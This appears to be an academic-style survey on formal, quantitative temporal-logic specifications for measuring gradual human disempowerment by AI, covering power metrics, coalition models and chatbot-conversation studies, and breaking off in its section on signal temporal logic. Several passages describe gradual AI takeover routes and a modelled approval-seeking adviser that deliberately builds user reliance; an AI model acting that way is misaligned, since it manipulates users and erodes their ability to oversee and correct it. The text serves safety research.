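# Quantitative temporal logics for the gradual and cumulative loss of human influence

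## Slow loss of influence and the language of traces

A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time, such as that the pressure in a boiler always stays below a limit or that a request eventually gets an answer. Engineers use these languages to specify what a machine or program must do, then have an algorithm check whether it does. In classical temporal logics, a statement is either true or false. Quantitative temporal logics give it a number, such as the margin by which the pressure stayed below its limit, or the average pressure over a long run. The difference matters most for quantities that shrink a little at a time, because a yes-or-no answer about them depends almost entirely on the chosen threshold. Human influence over AI systems, institutions and the course of events may be one of these quantities.

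### How influence could drain away

Most catastrophe scenarios for AI have a turning point, when a system escapes, deceives its overseers or seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route without one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they argue, is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought, and so have to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. This dependence is easy to miss because it has always been there. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the systems will no longer depend on people, and people will also lose much of their deliberate influence. A strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer who can use machines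 instead.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so the economy is mostly people producing things for other people. Once AI replaces human labour, most income no longer goes to workers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that hand decisions over to AI, and this can happen without anyone planning it. In culture, ideas that ruin communities have tended to disappear along with them, but this safeguard weakens when AI systems write, spread and select cultural material themselves. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and become less responsive to them, and a state that taxes AI profits and polices with machines would depend on its citizens even less.

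Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one of these systems to correct another only shifts the burden. If the state redistributes what workers lose, for example, citizens who live on state payments lose their economic leverage over the state, and the state gains leverage over them. Companies that profit from automation can meanwhile spend the proceeds on lobbying and persuasion, which leads to more automation.

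At the end of this path, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence, in which people stay prosperous while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks, from an absolute loss, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The relative loss is harder to detect because growth hides it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for measures of human influence and for research into the thresholds beyond which its loss becomes critical.

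Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios of gradual loss of influence, feedback only ever makes matters worse and society drifts towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies met resistance, political conflict and reversals. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will displace those who resist, but their argument is about incentives and is not evidence that resistance fails. Jedlička's objection weakens the case for forecasting a smooth decline, but we still need a way to describe decline, since a history that dips, recovers and dips again is harder to judge by eye than a smooth one.

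### Definitions built around an event

Official and expert documents define loss of control in ways that fit this picture badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its chapter on the subject covers only active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, and not the passive kind, where people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. A later chapter acknowledges that small losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across society until they cross some threshold, but it treats the idea as highly speculative and notes that empirical methods for detecting such aggregate effects are lacking.

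Legal texts are narrower. A California Assembly analysis of Senate Bill 53, the state's law on frontier AI models, lists loss of control among "critical safety incidents" when it causes death or bodily injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues quote it in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), concerns humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Barrett and colleagues themselves borrow from safety engineering, where a controller keeps a system within certain bounds, and describe loss of control as the condition of a system operating outside them.

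Some authors treat loss of control as a matter of degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, score twelve scenarios from 0 to 100 on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Each score still describes a separate event, and they exclude human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a broader definition that includes passively ceding control, and it lists a gradual build-up of AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence as one route. But it still defines loss of control by a state that the world has reached, in which AI is outside human control with no clear path back. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go furthest. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable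 goals and reliably achieve them, and they deny that it is binary. In their account, control varies with who has it and at what level, so a group can lose control of something minor and keep control of what matters more to it.

A yes-or-no definition applied to a decline of one per cent a year gives the answer "no" for decades and then "yes", though nothing distinguishes the year the answer changes from the year before. This defect matters more if slow loss is likely, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates gradual emergence as more likely than sudden emergence. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the concept described in *Gradual Disempowerment* still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within military AI, where small decreases in human control may go unnoticed until people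 have already ceded authority.

### What a formal specification is for

A definition that a computer can check has to be more exact than any of these. In guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), such a check has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The guarantee is only as good as the world model. A verifier cannot check a phrase like "meaningful human influence", because the specification has to be a mathematical object. Dalrymple and colleagues name probabilistic temporal logics among the languages that can express one. They also require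 an upper limit on the degree of satisfaction, so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and is then under no pressure to optimise further. A running total of influence over endless time does not meet this requirement, but an average that stays between 0 and 1 does. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* rules out strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable models with current methods, so for these models the approach is still an aspiration. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, from the British public research agency ARIA, plans an open-source toolkit for modelling systems, stating specifications about them and producing proof certificates.

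### States, traces and formulas

Suppose a model of a society moves forward in rounds, which could be days or years. A *state* is everything the model records about one round. In a toy model, a state might consist of who signs off the national budget and how much influence people have, written as a number h between 0 (none) and 1 (full). How to arrive at such a number is a separate, hard problem.

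A *trace* is the sequence of states that the model passes through, one per round, starting at round 0. It may be finite or infinite. When only influence matters, we can reduce the trace to its *influence signal*, the value of h in each round. For example, a three-round signal could be 0.9, 0.5, 0.7.

A *state predicate* is a yes-or-no statement about a single state. The predicate "h is at least 0.6" is true in rounds 0 and 2 of the example and false in round 1. Every predicate defines the set of states where it is true. Chin and colleagues treat goals as sets of desired world states, so their goals can be used in a formula unchanged.

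*Temporal logic* adds operators that reach across rounds, and three of them do most of the work.

- "Always p" is true on a trace if p holds in every round. In the example, "always h is at least 0.4" is true.
- "Eventually p" is true if p holds in at least one round. "Eventually h is at least 0.95" is false, since the highest value is 0.9.
- "p until q" is true if q holds in some round and p holds in every round before it. "h is at least 0.8 until h is at most 0.5" is true: round 1 has the value 0.5, and the only earlier round has 0.9.

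Operators can also be nested. "Always, if h is below 0.6, then eventually h is at least 0.6" means that every dip is followed by a recovery. The example satisfies this formula because the dip in round 1 ends in round 2.

A *quantitative semantics* assigns a formula a number on a trace instead of true or false. For "always h is at least 0.4", one natural rule subtracts the threshold from the lowest value of h, which gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Another rule might ignore the threshold and compute "always" as an average, which gives (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.7. The first number depends only on the worst round, while the second lets good rounds make up for bad ones. Much of the difference between quantitative logics comes from choices like this.

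In the probabilistic logics that Dalrymple and colleagues mention, each trace still either satisfies a formula or fails it, and a number gives the probability that a trace of the model satisfies it. A quantitative semantics in the sense above grades a single trace, without involving probability.

### Four test histories

Four influence signals, each running for ever, are enough to show how the logics differ.

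| History | Rule for h | Round 0 | Round 50 | Round 100 | Round 200 | Round 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | 0.99^t in round t | 1 | 0.605 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.007 |
| Brief lapse | 1, except 0 in round 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late loss | 1 up to and including round 199, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant partial influence | 0.6 throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

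In steady erosion, people lose one per cent of their remaining influence each round. The largest single drop, from round 0 to round 1, is 0.01. Influence falls below one half in round 69 and never reaches zero.

Constant partial influence satisfies the yes-or-no formula "always h is at least 0.3". The brief lapse violates it in round 50, steady erosion from round 120 onward, and late loss from round 200 onward. The formula doesn't distinguish these three violations, although the brief lapse has a single bad round and the other two histories have infinitely many. With a threshold of 0.7, all four histories fail. This formula and the later ones about influence are illustrations rather than established specifications, and their thresholds apply only to these examples.

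Late loss is the easiest history to classify. People have no influence from round 200 onward, and nearly every reader would call that disempowerment. Readers may still disagree about how bad the history is as a whole. If a round is a year, two hundred rounds of full influence matter a great deal to a reader who cares mostly about the next few generations, but they count for nothing to a reader who compares them with the endless future without influence that follows.

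Steady erosion is the closest of the four to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Jedlička would presumably find it the least believable, since nobody in it ever pushes back successfully. Many readers would call it disempowerment but disagree about when it happens. Someone who reserves the word for total loss could deny that it ever happens, because h stays above zero in every round.

People also disagree about the brief lapse for another reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also scores human agency from 0 to 1, and its definition of permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. The lapse fails the second condition because full influence returns one round later. If people made an irreversible decision during the lapse, such as signing away control of an army, and could not undo it in round 51, it is doubtful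 that h should have returned to 1. An objection based on such a decision is therefore more about how influence is measured than about the logic.

Constant partial influence involves no loss, so it counts as disempowerment only if the term means having less influence than people ought to have, in which case it may be present in every round. Kulveit and colleagues call present-day societies only "fairly aligned" with what people want, so a value below 1 need not mean that AI has taken anything away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats which forms of influence matter as a partly normative question, and acknowledges that a single score doesn't show how influence is spread among people. A score of 0.6 could describe a world where everybody has a moderate say, or one where six people in ten have a full say and the other four have none.

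## Measures of human influence that a formula can read

The four test histories stipulate h. In a real model or a real society, someone has to compute it, and a formula applied to a bad signal returns a precise number for the wrong thing. Asking people how much influence they have is unlikely to be enough. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a loss that might feel like convenience or relief. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argued that AI systems can reshape what people want, so a system that does exactly what people intend may still leave them with less control. They concluded that human agency needs to be evaluated separately from reward and intent.

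Work from 2025 and 2026 offers four candidate measures of human influence: the number of goals a person could attain, the value a person could secure regardless of what an AI adviser says, the membership of the groups that can settle a decision, and records of what people do when they talk to a chatbot.

### Counting attainable goals

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) measure power by how many different goals a person could attain, regardless of what the person currently wants. They intend the measure as an objective for AI systems to increase, but it can also be used to assess how much power people have in a given state. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) revise the measure and derive most of its form from axioms. The revised measure builds from single goals to individual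 people and then to whole populations.

A goal here is a state predicate, such as "the town has a hospital". For one person and one goal, *goal-attainment capability* C has three cases:

- C = 1 in any state where the goal holds.
- C = 0 in a terminal state (one where the model stops) if the goal does not hold there.
- In every other state, C = γ × the expected value of C in the next state. Here γ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later attainment count for less.

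The calculation of the expected value assumes that the person pursues the goal, with whatever mistakes the model of human behaviour includes, and that the AI system follows its actual policy. It averages over the goals that other people might pursue. If a person has a 50% chance of attaining a goal next round and no chance after that, and γ is 0.98, then C is 0.49. The axioms require C to be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and to depend continuously and increasingly on the values one round ahead. Other formulas also satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham pick plain discounting because it is the simplest.

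*Individual power* I adds up these capabilities over all the goals a person might have:

I = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ), with ζ greater than 1.

Suppose a person can choose among k outcomes, each a separate goal and certain to follow once chosen. Ignoring the small discount for waiting, every C is 1, the sum is k, and I = log₂ k. Eight outcomes give 3 bits, equivalent to three free yes-or-no choices. If the same outcome follows whatever the person does, one goal has C = 1 and the other seven have C = 0, so I = log₂ 1 = 0. If a fair lottery picks one of the eight outcomes regardless of what the person does, each C is 1/8. With ζ = 2, the sum is 8 × 1/64 = 1/8, and I = −3. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly because of this symmetry, which puts pure chance as far below zero as full control is above it.

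This shape follows from several axioms. An unattainable goal must add nothing to a person's power. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise power, so choosing between two certain outcomes gives more power than choosing between two coin tosses. When a person faces two unrelated situations at once, their total power must be the sum of their power in each, which is why the measure uses a logarithm.

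Adding options can reduce a person's power. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who picks the intended item from a menu of k with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how rational the person is. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, a menu of six gives 1.09 bits of power and a menu of twenty gives 0.65, because with twenty items the person picks the wrong one most of the time. A signal built on I can therefore fall even when nobody has removed an option.

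*Present aggregate power* P combines the individuals:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI)), with ξ greater than 0.

A person with little power adds a large term to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower P. Someone with unlimited power adds nothing, as one axiom requires. Another axiom requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order, so P can distinguish the two worlds that share a single score of 0.6. In an example with ten people, 3 bits counts as a full say and ξ is 1. If everybody has 1.8 bits, P is −1.52. If six people have 3 bits and four have none, the average is still 1.8 bits, but P is −2.25.

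The parameter ξ also determines how strongly P protects a person's last bit of choice. Heitzig and Potham prove (Corollary 4.1) that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, raising k people from 1 bit to any higher level cannot offset reducing one other person from 1 bit to 0. Before the change, these k + 1 people together contribute (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1, to the sum. Afterwards, the person reduced to 0 bits contributes 2^0 = 1 and the others still contribute a positive amount, so the sum has grown and P has fallen.

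With ξ = 1, this prevents the loss of a person's last bit from being outweighed by one other person's gains, but not by two people's. Three people with 1 bit each contribute 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3, the total falls to 1.25 and P improves. Preventing the gains of eight billion others from outweighing one person's loss requires a ξ of about 33, at which point P depends almost entirely on the least powerful people alive. No measurement could settle the value of ξ. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

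For n equally powerful people, P = ξI − log₂ n, so doubling the population lowers P by one bit even if nobody has lost any power. A formula about slow loss could therefore count population growth as a loss of influence. Using an average instead of the sum would prevent this.

The other feature is the scale. Both I and P are measured in bits and can be negative, so they need rescaling to fit between 0 and 1, and this can be done in more than one way. For example, a person might start with eight effective options and lose one per cent of the remaining ones each round. As a share of the original eight, the options follow steady erosion and never reach zero. In bits, the same history falls in a straight line by 0.0145 a round and passes zero in round 207. A yes-or-no formula gives the same answer on either scale if its threshold is converted to match. Margins and averages depend on the scale,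 so anyone who writes a quantitative specification has to justify the scale as well as the threshold.

A more serious worry is that C takes the AI system's actual policy as given. If AI systems run everything and grant every wish, I is high because people can attain a great many goals, yet they depend entirely on the systems continuing to cooperate. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest computing the measure as if the AI system had some small probability, in any round, of breaking down or turning against people. That probability determines how much the measure reflects people's dependence, and someone has to guess it.

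A further formula aggregates P over time with discounting. In a small model without loops, a computer can calculate C exactly by working backwards from the terminal states. The 2025 paper also approximates the measure with reinforcement learning. Both approaches need a world model, a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave, and nobody has these for a whole society.

### What a person can still guarantee

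*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI system that can only give advice. People can always ignore the advice, but Oberman argues that they may gradually stop doing so. For example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds them reliable, stops checking them, and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

In the model, reliance ε is the fraction of behaviour that follows the advice. With probability 1 − ε the person does what they would have done anyway, and with probability ε they do what the message directs. Reliance itself changes from round to round:

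ε' = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

The number η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and it acts only on the independence still left, 1 − ε. The number δ is the rate at which reliance fades. Let h = 1 − ε be the influence signal. Substituting 1 − h for ε gives

h' = δ + (1 − δ − η)h.

If reliance never fades, δ is 0 and h' = (1 − η)h. With η = 0.01 and full influence at the start, h in round t is 0.99^t, which is the steady-erosion history. One possible mechanism for that history is therefore an adviser whose every message converts one per cent of the remaining independence into reliance.

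If δ is above zero, influence stops falling when h' = h, which gives h = δ/(η + δ). With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.015 this level is 0.6, so the same adviser produces constant partial influence once reliance has settled. Someone who starts at full influence is at 0.71 in round 50 and 0.63 in round 100. Late loss is also possible, if δ is 0 and no message builds reliance until one with η = 1 arrives in round 199. The brief lapse is impossible because Oberman requires η + δ to be at most 1, so an adviser that can capture a person completely in one round leaves δ at 0, and reliance never fades again.

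Following advice is not bad in itself, so Oberman pairs reliance with a measure of human power, defined as the value a person can still guarantee. For any given preferences, this guaranteed value W is what the person gets when they choose the best policy they can and the adviser then sends whichever messages do the most damage. The calculation holds ε fixed at its current level. Taking the worst case is a normative choice, which Oberman links to the republican idea that people are unfree when somebody could interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone does.

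If the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, more reliance never raises the guaranteed value, whatever the person's preferences. For payoffs between 0 and 1 per round and a discount factor γ, a reliance of ε reduces the guaranteed value by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, total value cannot exceed 10, and a reliance of 5% could reduce the guaranteed value by up to 5.

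Oberman's smallest example illustrates W. In each round, a person does either a hard task, which they value at 1, or an easy task, which they value at 0. Without an adviser, they would always do the hard task. If a hostile adviser always recommends the easy task, the person gets 1 − ε per round, so guaranteed value and h coincide in this example. If the adviser recommends the hard task instead, the person gets 1 per round, but the guarantee is still only 1 − ε because the person could not resist if the recommendations changed.

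To separate these cases, Oberman splits the loss at time t into parts:

loss = displacement + channel − benevolence credit

Displacement is the fall in what the person could attain alone, because the world has moved to a worse state. The channel term is the gap between what they could attain alone now and what they can guarantee with the adviser in place. The credit is what the actual adviser gives them beyond the guarantee. Another of Oberman's examples illustrates displacement. It has a good state worth 1 per round and a bad state worth 0 that the person cannot leave, and every message steers towards the bad one. With reliance constant at 0.01, the chance of still being in the good state after t rounds is 0.99^t. The table gives the loss in round 100 with γ = 0.95, where the most a person can attain is 20.

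| | Hostile adviser, steady erosion | Same reliance, adviser now helps | Two states, reliance fixed at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ε in round 100 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Displacement | 0 | 0 | 12.68 |
| Channel | 12.68 | 12.68 | 1.17 |
| Benevolence credit | 0 | 12.68 | 0 |
| Loss | 12.68 | 0 | 13.85 |

In the two-state case, a formula applied to 1 − ε would register almost no loss in any round. A better signal is guaranteed value as a share of what the person could attain alone at the start. Its average in round 100 is 0.31. On any single trace, the signal stays at 0.84 until the slip happens and then drops to zero, so each trace looks like late loss, and the smooth decline appears only in the average over many traces. A quantitative semantics would measure the sudden drops rather than the smooth average.

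In Oberman's model, an adviser has a reason to build reliance because its reward is user approval, and users who already defer second-guess less and approve more. Suppose a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 in the first round and, starting from zero reliance, raises ε by 0.01. Every later round then brings 0.01 more approval, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per round. These gains total 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.102 in a 16-round session, which is more. If reliance returns to zero between sessions, the optimal adviser therefore builds reliance in 16-round sessions but not in 15-round ones, although its reward function is the same in both.

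In an open-ended relationship where reliance never fades, the same adviser follows the steady-erosion curve for 64 rounds and then stops, with h at about 0.53, because too little independence is left to make another message worthwhile. With γ = 0.99, it continues until h is about 0.1. Approval-seeking can explain a long stretch of steady erosion, but it explains most of the curve only if the adviser is very patient.

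Oberman notes that the model applies a single ε to every area of life, keeps preferences fixed, and assumes that people's unaided skills do not decay with disuse. The last assumption makes the measured loss too small, because the model always compares people with how they were at the start. The model also does not represent someone who learns from advice and forms a better plan of their own.

### Who can settle a decision

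Institutions make many of the decisions that matter for gradual disempowerment, and these are awkward to describe in terms of individual power. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) borrow from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members, when they agree, settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and composition of the minimal ones.

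For example, in a committee of five that votes by simple majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. Suppose AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

| People | AI systems | Minimal coalitions of people only | Minimal coalitions with at least one person | Average share of people in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.8 |
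| 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimal coalition size is three in every row, so size alone does not reveal the takeover. The composition of the coalitions does change, and two counts, each divided by ten, measure it. The number of all-human coalitions shows whether people can get something done without an AI system's agreement, and it falls by more than half when AI systems take the first seat. The number with at least one person shows whether AI systems need any human agreement, and it does not change until they take the third seat. Someone who cares about human initiative would therefore date the loss earlier than someone who cares about a human veto.

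Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can erode collective agency. People can disappear from decision-making roles, AI systems can join the deciding groups, as in the table, or AI systems can control the agenda by choosing which options people see. Agenda control is the hardest to detect. If an AI system cuts ten options to two and five people then vote, every coalition on the committee is still human, and the metrics show no loss of human influence unless somebody has recorded the eight missing options. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that people would not even know what the system had left out.

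The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Social choice theorists have long studied similar structures, which they call oligarchies, and *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) surveys several results in which voting rules lead to one. The model's definition applies regardless of who is in the coalition. A human jury that decides everything unanimously would meet it, because its only minimal coalition is the whole jury, while the all-AI committee in the last row of the table would not, because it has ten minimal coalitions. A monitor for human influence therefore has to check who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are.

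The mathematics also doesn't make the end state permanent by itself. Boudreaux gives practical reasons for expecting it to last: AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. These reasons are plausible, but they could hold for some institutions, such as an army, and not for others, such as a school board.

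Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as military decisions. Such a rule translates directly into temporal logic, for example as "always, every minimal coalition contains at least one person". The committee satisfies this formula with three people and violates it with two.

### What people do with a chatbot

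The three measures described so far are mostly theoretical. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions.

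A small language model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion and for four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependency and personal vulnerability. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases.

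Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above 0.01%. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software, which made up around 40% of all use. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users who regretted sending a message the AI had drafted. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%, and regard these as lower bounds because people rarely return to tell the chatbot about their regrets.

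The most relevant result for a formula about gradual loss is that moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, in conversations on which users had left feedback. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and a change in who leaves feedback could explain it. Users also gave conversations with such potential more approval than average. That fits Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance, although a preference for flattery would produce the same pattern.

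Subtracting 0.076% from 1 does not give a valid h, because the rate counts conversations. A thousand people with one bad conversation each give the same rate as one person with a thousand. Sharma and colleagues expect repeated distortions to compound, but their analysis cannot track anyone from week to week because it works on single transcripts to protect privacy.

### Having influence and using it

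Sharma and colleagues say that their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. If an AI system drafts a public comment that misstates what its user thinks, the user has been disempowered by that definition, even though they could still write a faithful comment tomorrow. A lost skill counts only if people need it to see accurately or to act on their values. Heitzig and Potham, Oberman, and Moon and Boudreaux all measure what people *could* do, which depends on possible futures as well as the actual one.

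| Measure | Scale | What it takes to compute | Possession or exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and P (Heitzig and Potham) | One person, or a population as a sum of individuals | World model, list of goals, model of human behaviour | Possession, given what the AI actually does |
| Guaranteed value (Oberman) | One person and one adviser | Model of choices and payoffs, estimate of ε | Possession, against the worst adviser |
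| Coalition metrics (Moon and Boudreaux) | One decision-making body at a time | Decision rules and membership, and the agenda if AI sets it | Possession, as the rules assign it |
| Distortion rates (Sharma and colleagues) | Millions of conversations | Transcripts and a classifier | Exercise |

Possession of influence is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because people can be content using their influence until they need it and find they have lost it. But possession is hard to observe. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, but a falling override rate could mean either that people have stopped paying attention or that the recommendations have improved. Telling these apart requires an experiment, such as occasionally inserting a bad recommendation to see whether anyone objects.

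The measures of possession can also give conflicting results. If all five human members of the earlier committee rely on the same AI adviser with ε = 0.9, the coalition metrics show no loss, because every minimal coalition is still human. Yet if the members' lapses into following advice are independent, three or more of them act on their own judgement in fewer than one vote in a hundred. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics track who holds the votes, and Oberman's ε tracks whose judgement decides them. Human influence can fall on either measure without falling on the other, so a specification for such an institution would need at least two signals and a rule for combining them.

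## Thresholds and the margin by which they are kept

The simplest specification for an influence signal sets a limit and is satisfied if the signal stays within it. Some yes-or-no formulas like this miss a decline of one per cent a round and others detect it late, but a small addition to the model lets them detect a decline of any speed.

### Floors, step limits and look-backs

A *floor* is a formula such as the earlier "always h is at least 0.3". Steady erosion violates this floor only in round 120, when people have already lost 70% of their influence. It would violate a floor of 0.9 in round 11, but constant partial influence would violate that floor in round 0, although nobody in that history loses any influence.

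A floor also misses any erosion that stops above it. In Oberman's model of an AI adviser, suppose each message converts 0.5% of the remaining independence into reliance, and reliance fades at the same rate. If influence h starts at 1, it equals 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99^t in round t. Influence falls towards half its starting level, but "always h is at least 0.3" remains true. A floor of 0.55 would detect this loss in round 230 but would miss a loss that stops at 0.56.

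A *step limit* restricts how fast h may fall, for example "h never falls by more than 0.01 from one round to the next". Steady erosion satisfies this formula in every round while h goes to zero, because its largest drop is exactly 0.01. The brief lapse and late loss both violate it with a drop of 1. A proportional limit of 0.5% of h's current value per round excludes steady erosion at the first step, but it allows an erosion of 0.4% per round, under which h also goes to zero. Only a limit of zero would exclude every slow erosion, and it would also forbid every temporary dip.

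A step limit gives people time to notice a decline in h and respond. If h starts at 1 and never falls by more than 0.01 a round, it stays at or above 0.3 for at least the first 70 rounds.

A *look-back* formula compares h with its earlier values, for example "from round 50 onward, h is at least its value 50 rounds earlier minus 0.2". Steady erosion violates this formula in round 50, by which point h has fallen by 0.39. Erosion of 0.4% per round never lowers h by more than 0.18 in 50 rounds, so it always satisfies the formula, even though h is below 0.3 from round 301 onward.

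Look-backs have another weakness if people use them as a running alarm, because the alarm stops once too little influence is left for another large loss. Under steady erosion, it starts in round 50 and stops in round 118, when h is about 0.31. In late loss, it stops in round 250, because h was already zero 50 rounds earlier.

### Putting the past into the state

These formulas rely on a fixed level or a short memory. Someone who prefers yes-or-no methods can reply that the model should record more of the past. Computer scientists have done this since at least the 1970s with *history variables*, which record past behaviour in the current state. Lamport and Merz (2017) explain in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* that such a variable doesn't alter how the rest of the system behaves, and that nobody has to build it into the real system. Their example is a server that receives numbers and reports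 whether each is the largest or smallest so far. The model can store every number received, but storing only the current minimum and maximum works just as well.

The same method works for influence. Let m be the highest value of h so far, and let S be the accumulated shortfall, which grows by 1 − h in every round. Both are part of the current state, so a state predicate can depend on them. The table gives the first round in which each history violates a limit on m − h or on S.

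| History | "Always m − h is at most 0.2" | "Always S is at most 30" |
|---|---|---|
| Steady erosion | 23 | 89 |
| Erosion of 0.4% per round | 56 | 133 |
| Erosion that levels off at 0.5 | 51 | 133 |
| Brief lapse | 50 | never |
| Late loss | 200 | 230 |
| Constant partial influence | never | 75 |

The limit on m − h detects every erosion that eventually removes more than 0.2, however slowly. The limit on S accepts the brief lapse and rejects lasting losses. Yes-or-no specifications can therefore register slow loss, and the ones that fail to do so lack the relevant memory.

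The limits on m − h and S are each biased in their own way. The limit on m − h rejects a society that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.6, but accepts one that stays at 0.6 throughout, so it penalises a society for having once had more influence. The limit on S eventually rejects any history that stays a fixed distance below full influence, however small that distance is. S needs a time window or some rule for forgiving old shortfalls.

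This reply still relies partly on quantitative methods, because S is a numerical evaluation of the whole history and the yes-or-no formula only compares it with a threshold at the end. Whoever writes the specification still has to decide what to add up and how to weigh it, which is most of the work of choosing a quantitative semantics. The formula also gives the same verdict for a shortfall of 31 as for one of 3,000.

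Memory also adds computation. If a model records h in steps of 0.01, S can take 3,001 values up to the limit of 30, plus one more for "over the limit", so the model may need up to 3,002 times as many states. This method is harder to use for a specification about an average over an endless trace, because the running total has no such limit.

### Signal temporal logic and its robustness

*Signal temporal logic*, or STL, keeps the thresholds but also reports how far a trace is from crossing them. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced it for signals that vary continuously in time. It works equally well in rounds. There are four ways to build a formula:

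- A predicate f ≥ 0, where f is a number computed from the current state. For the floor of 0.3, f is h − 0.3.
- "Not φ", where φ is any formula.
- "φ and ψ", for any two formulas.
- "φ until[a,b] ψ", which is the familiar "until" with the extra condition that ψ holds between a and b rounds from now.

The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually[a,b] φ" means "true until[a,b] φ", and "always[a,b] φ" means "not eventually[a,b] not φ". Intervals are relative to the round where the formula is evaluated, which matters when operators are nested. For example, "always[0,99] eventually[0,10] h ≥ 0.5" means that for each of the first hundred rounds, h is at least 0.5 in that round or in one of the next ten.

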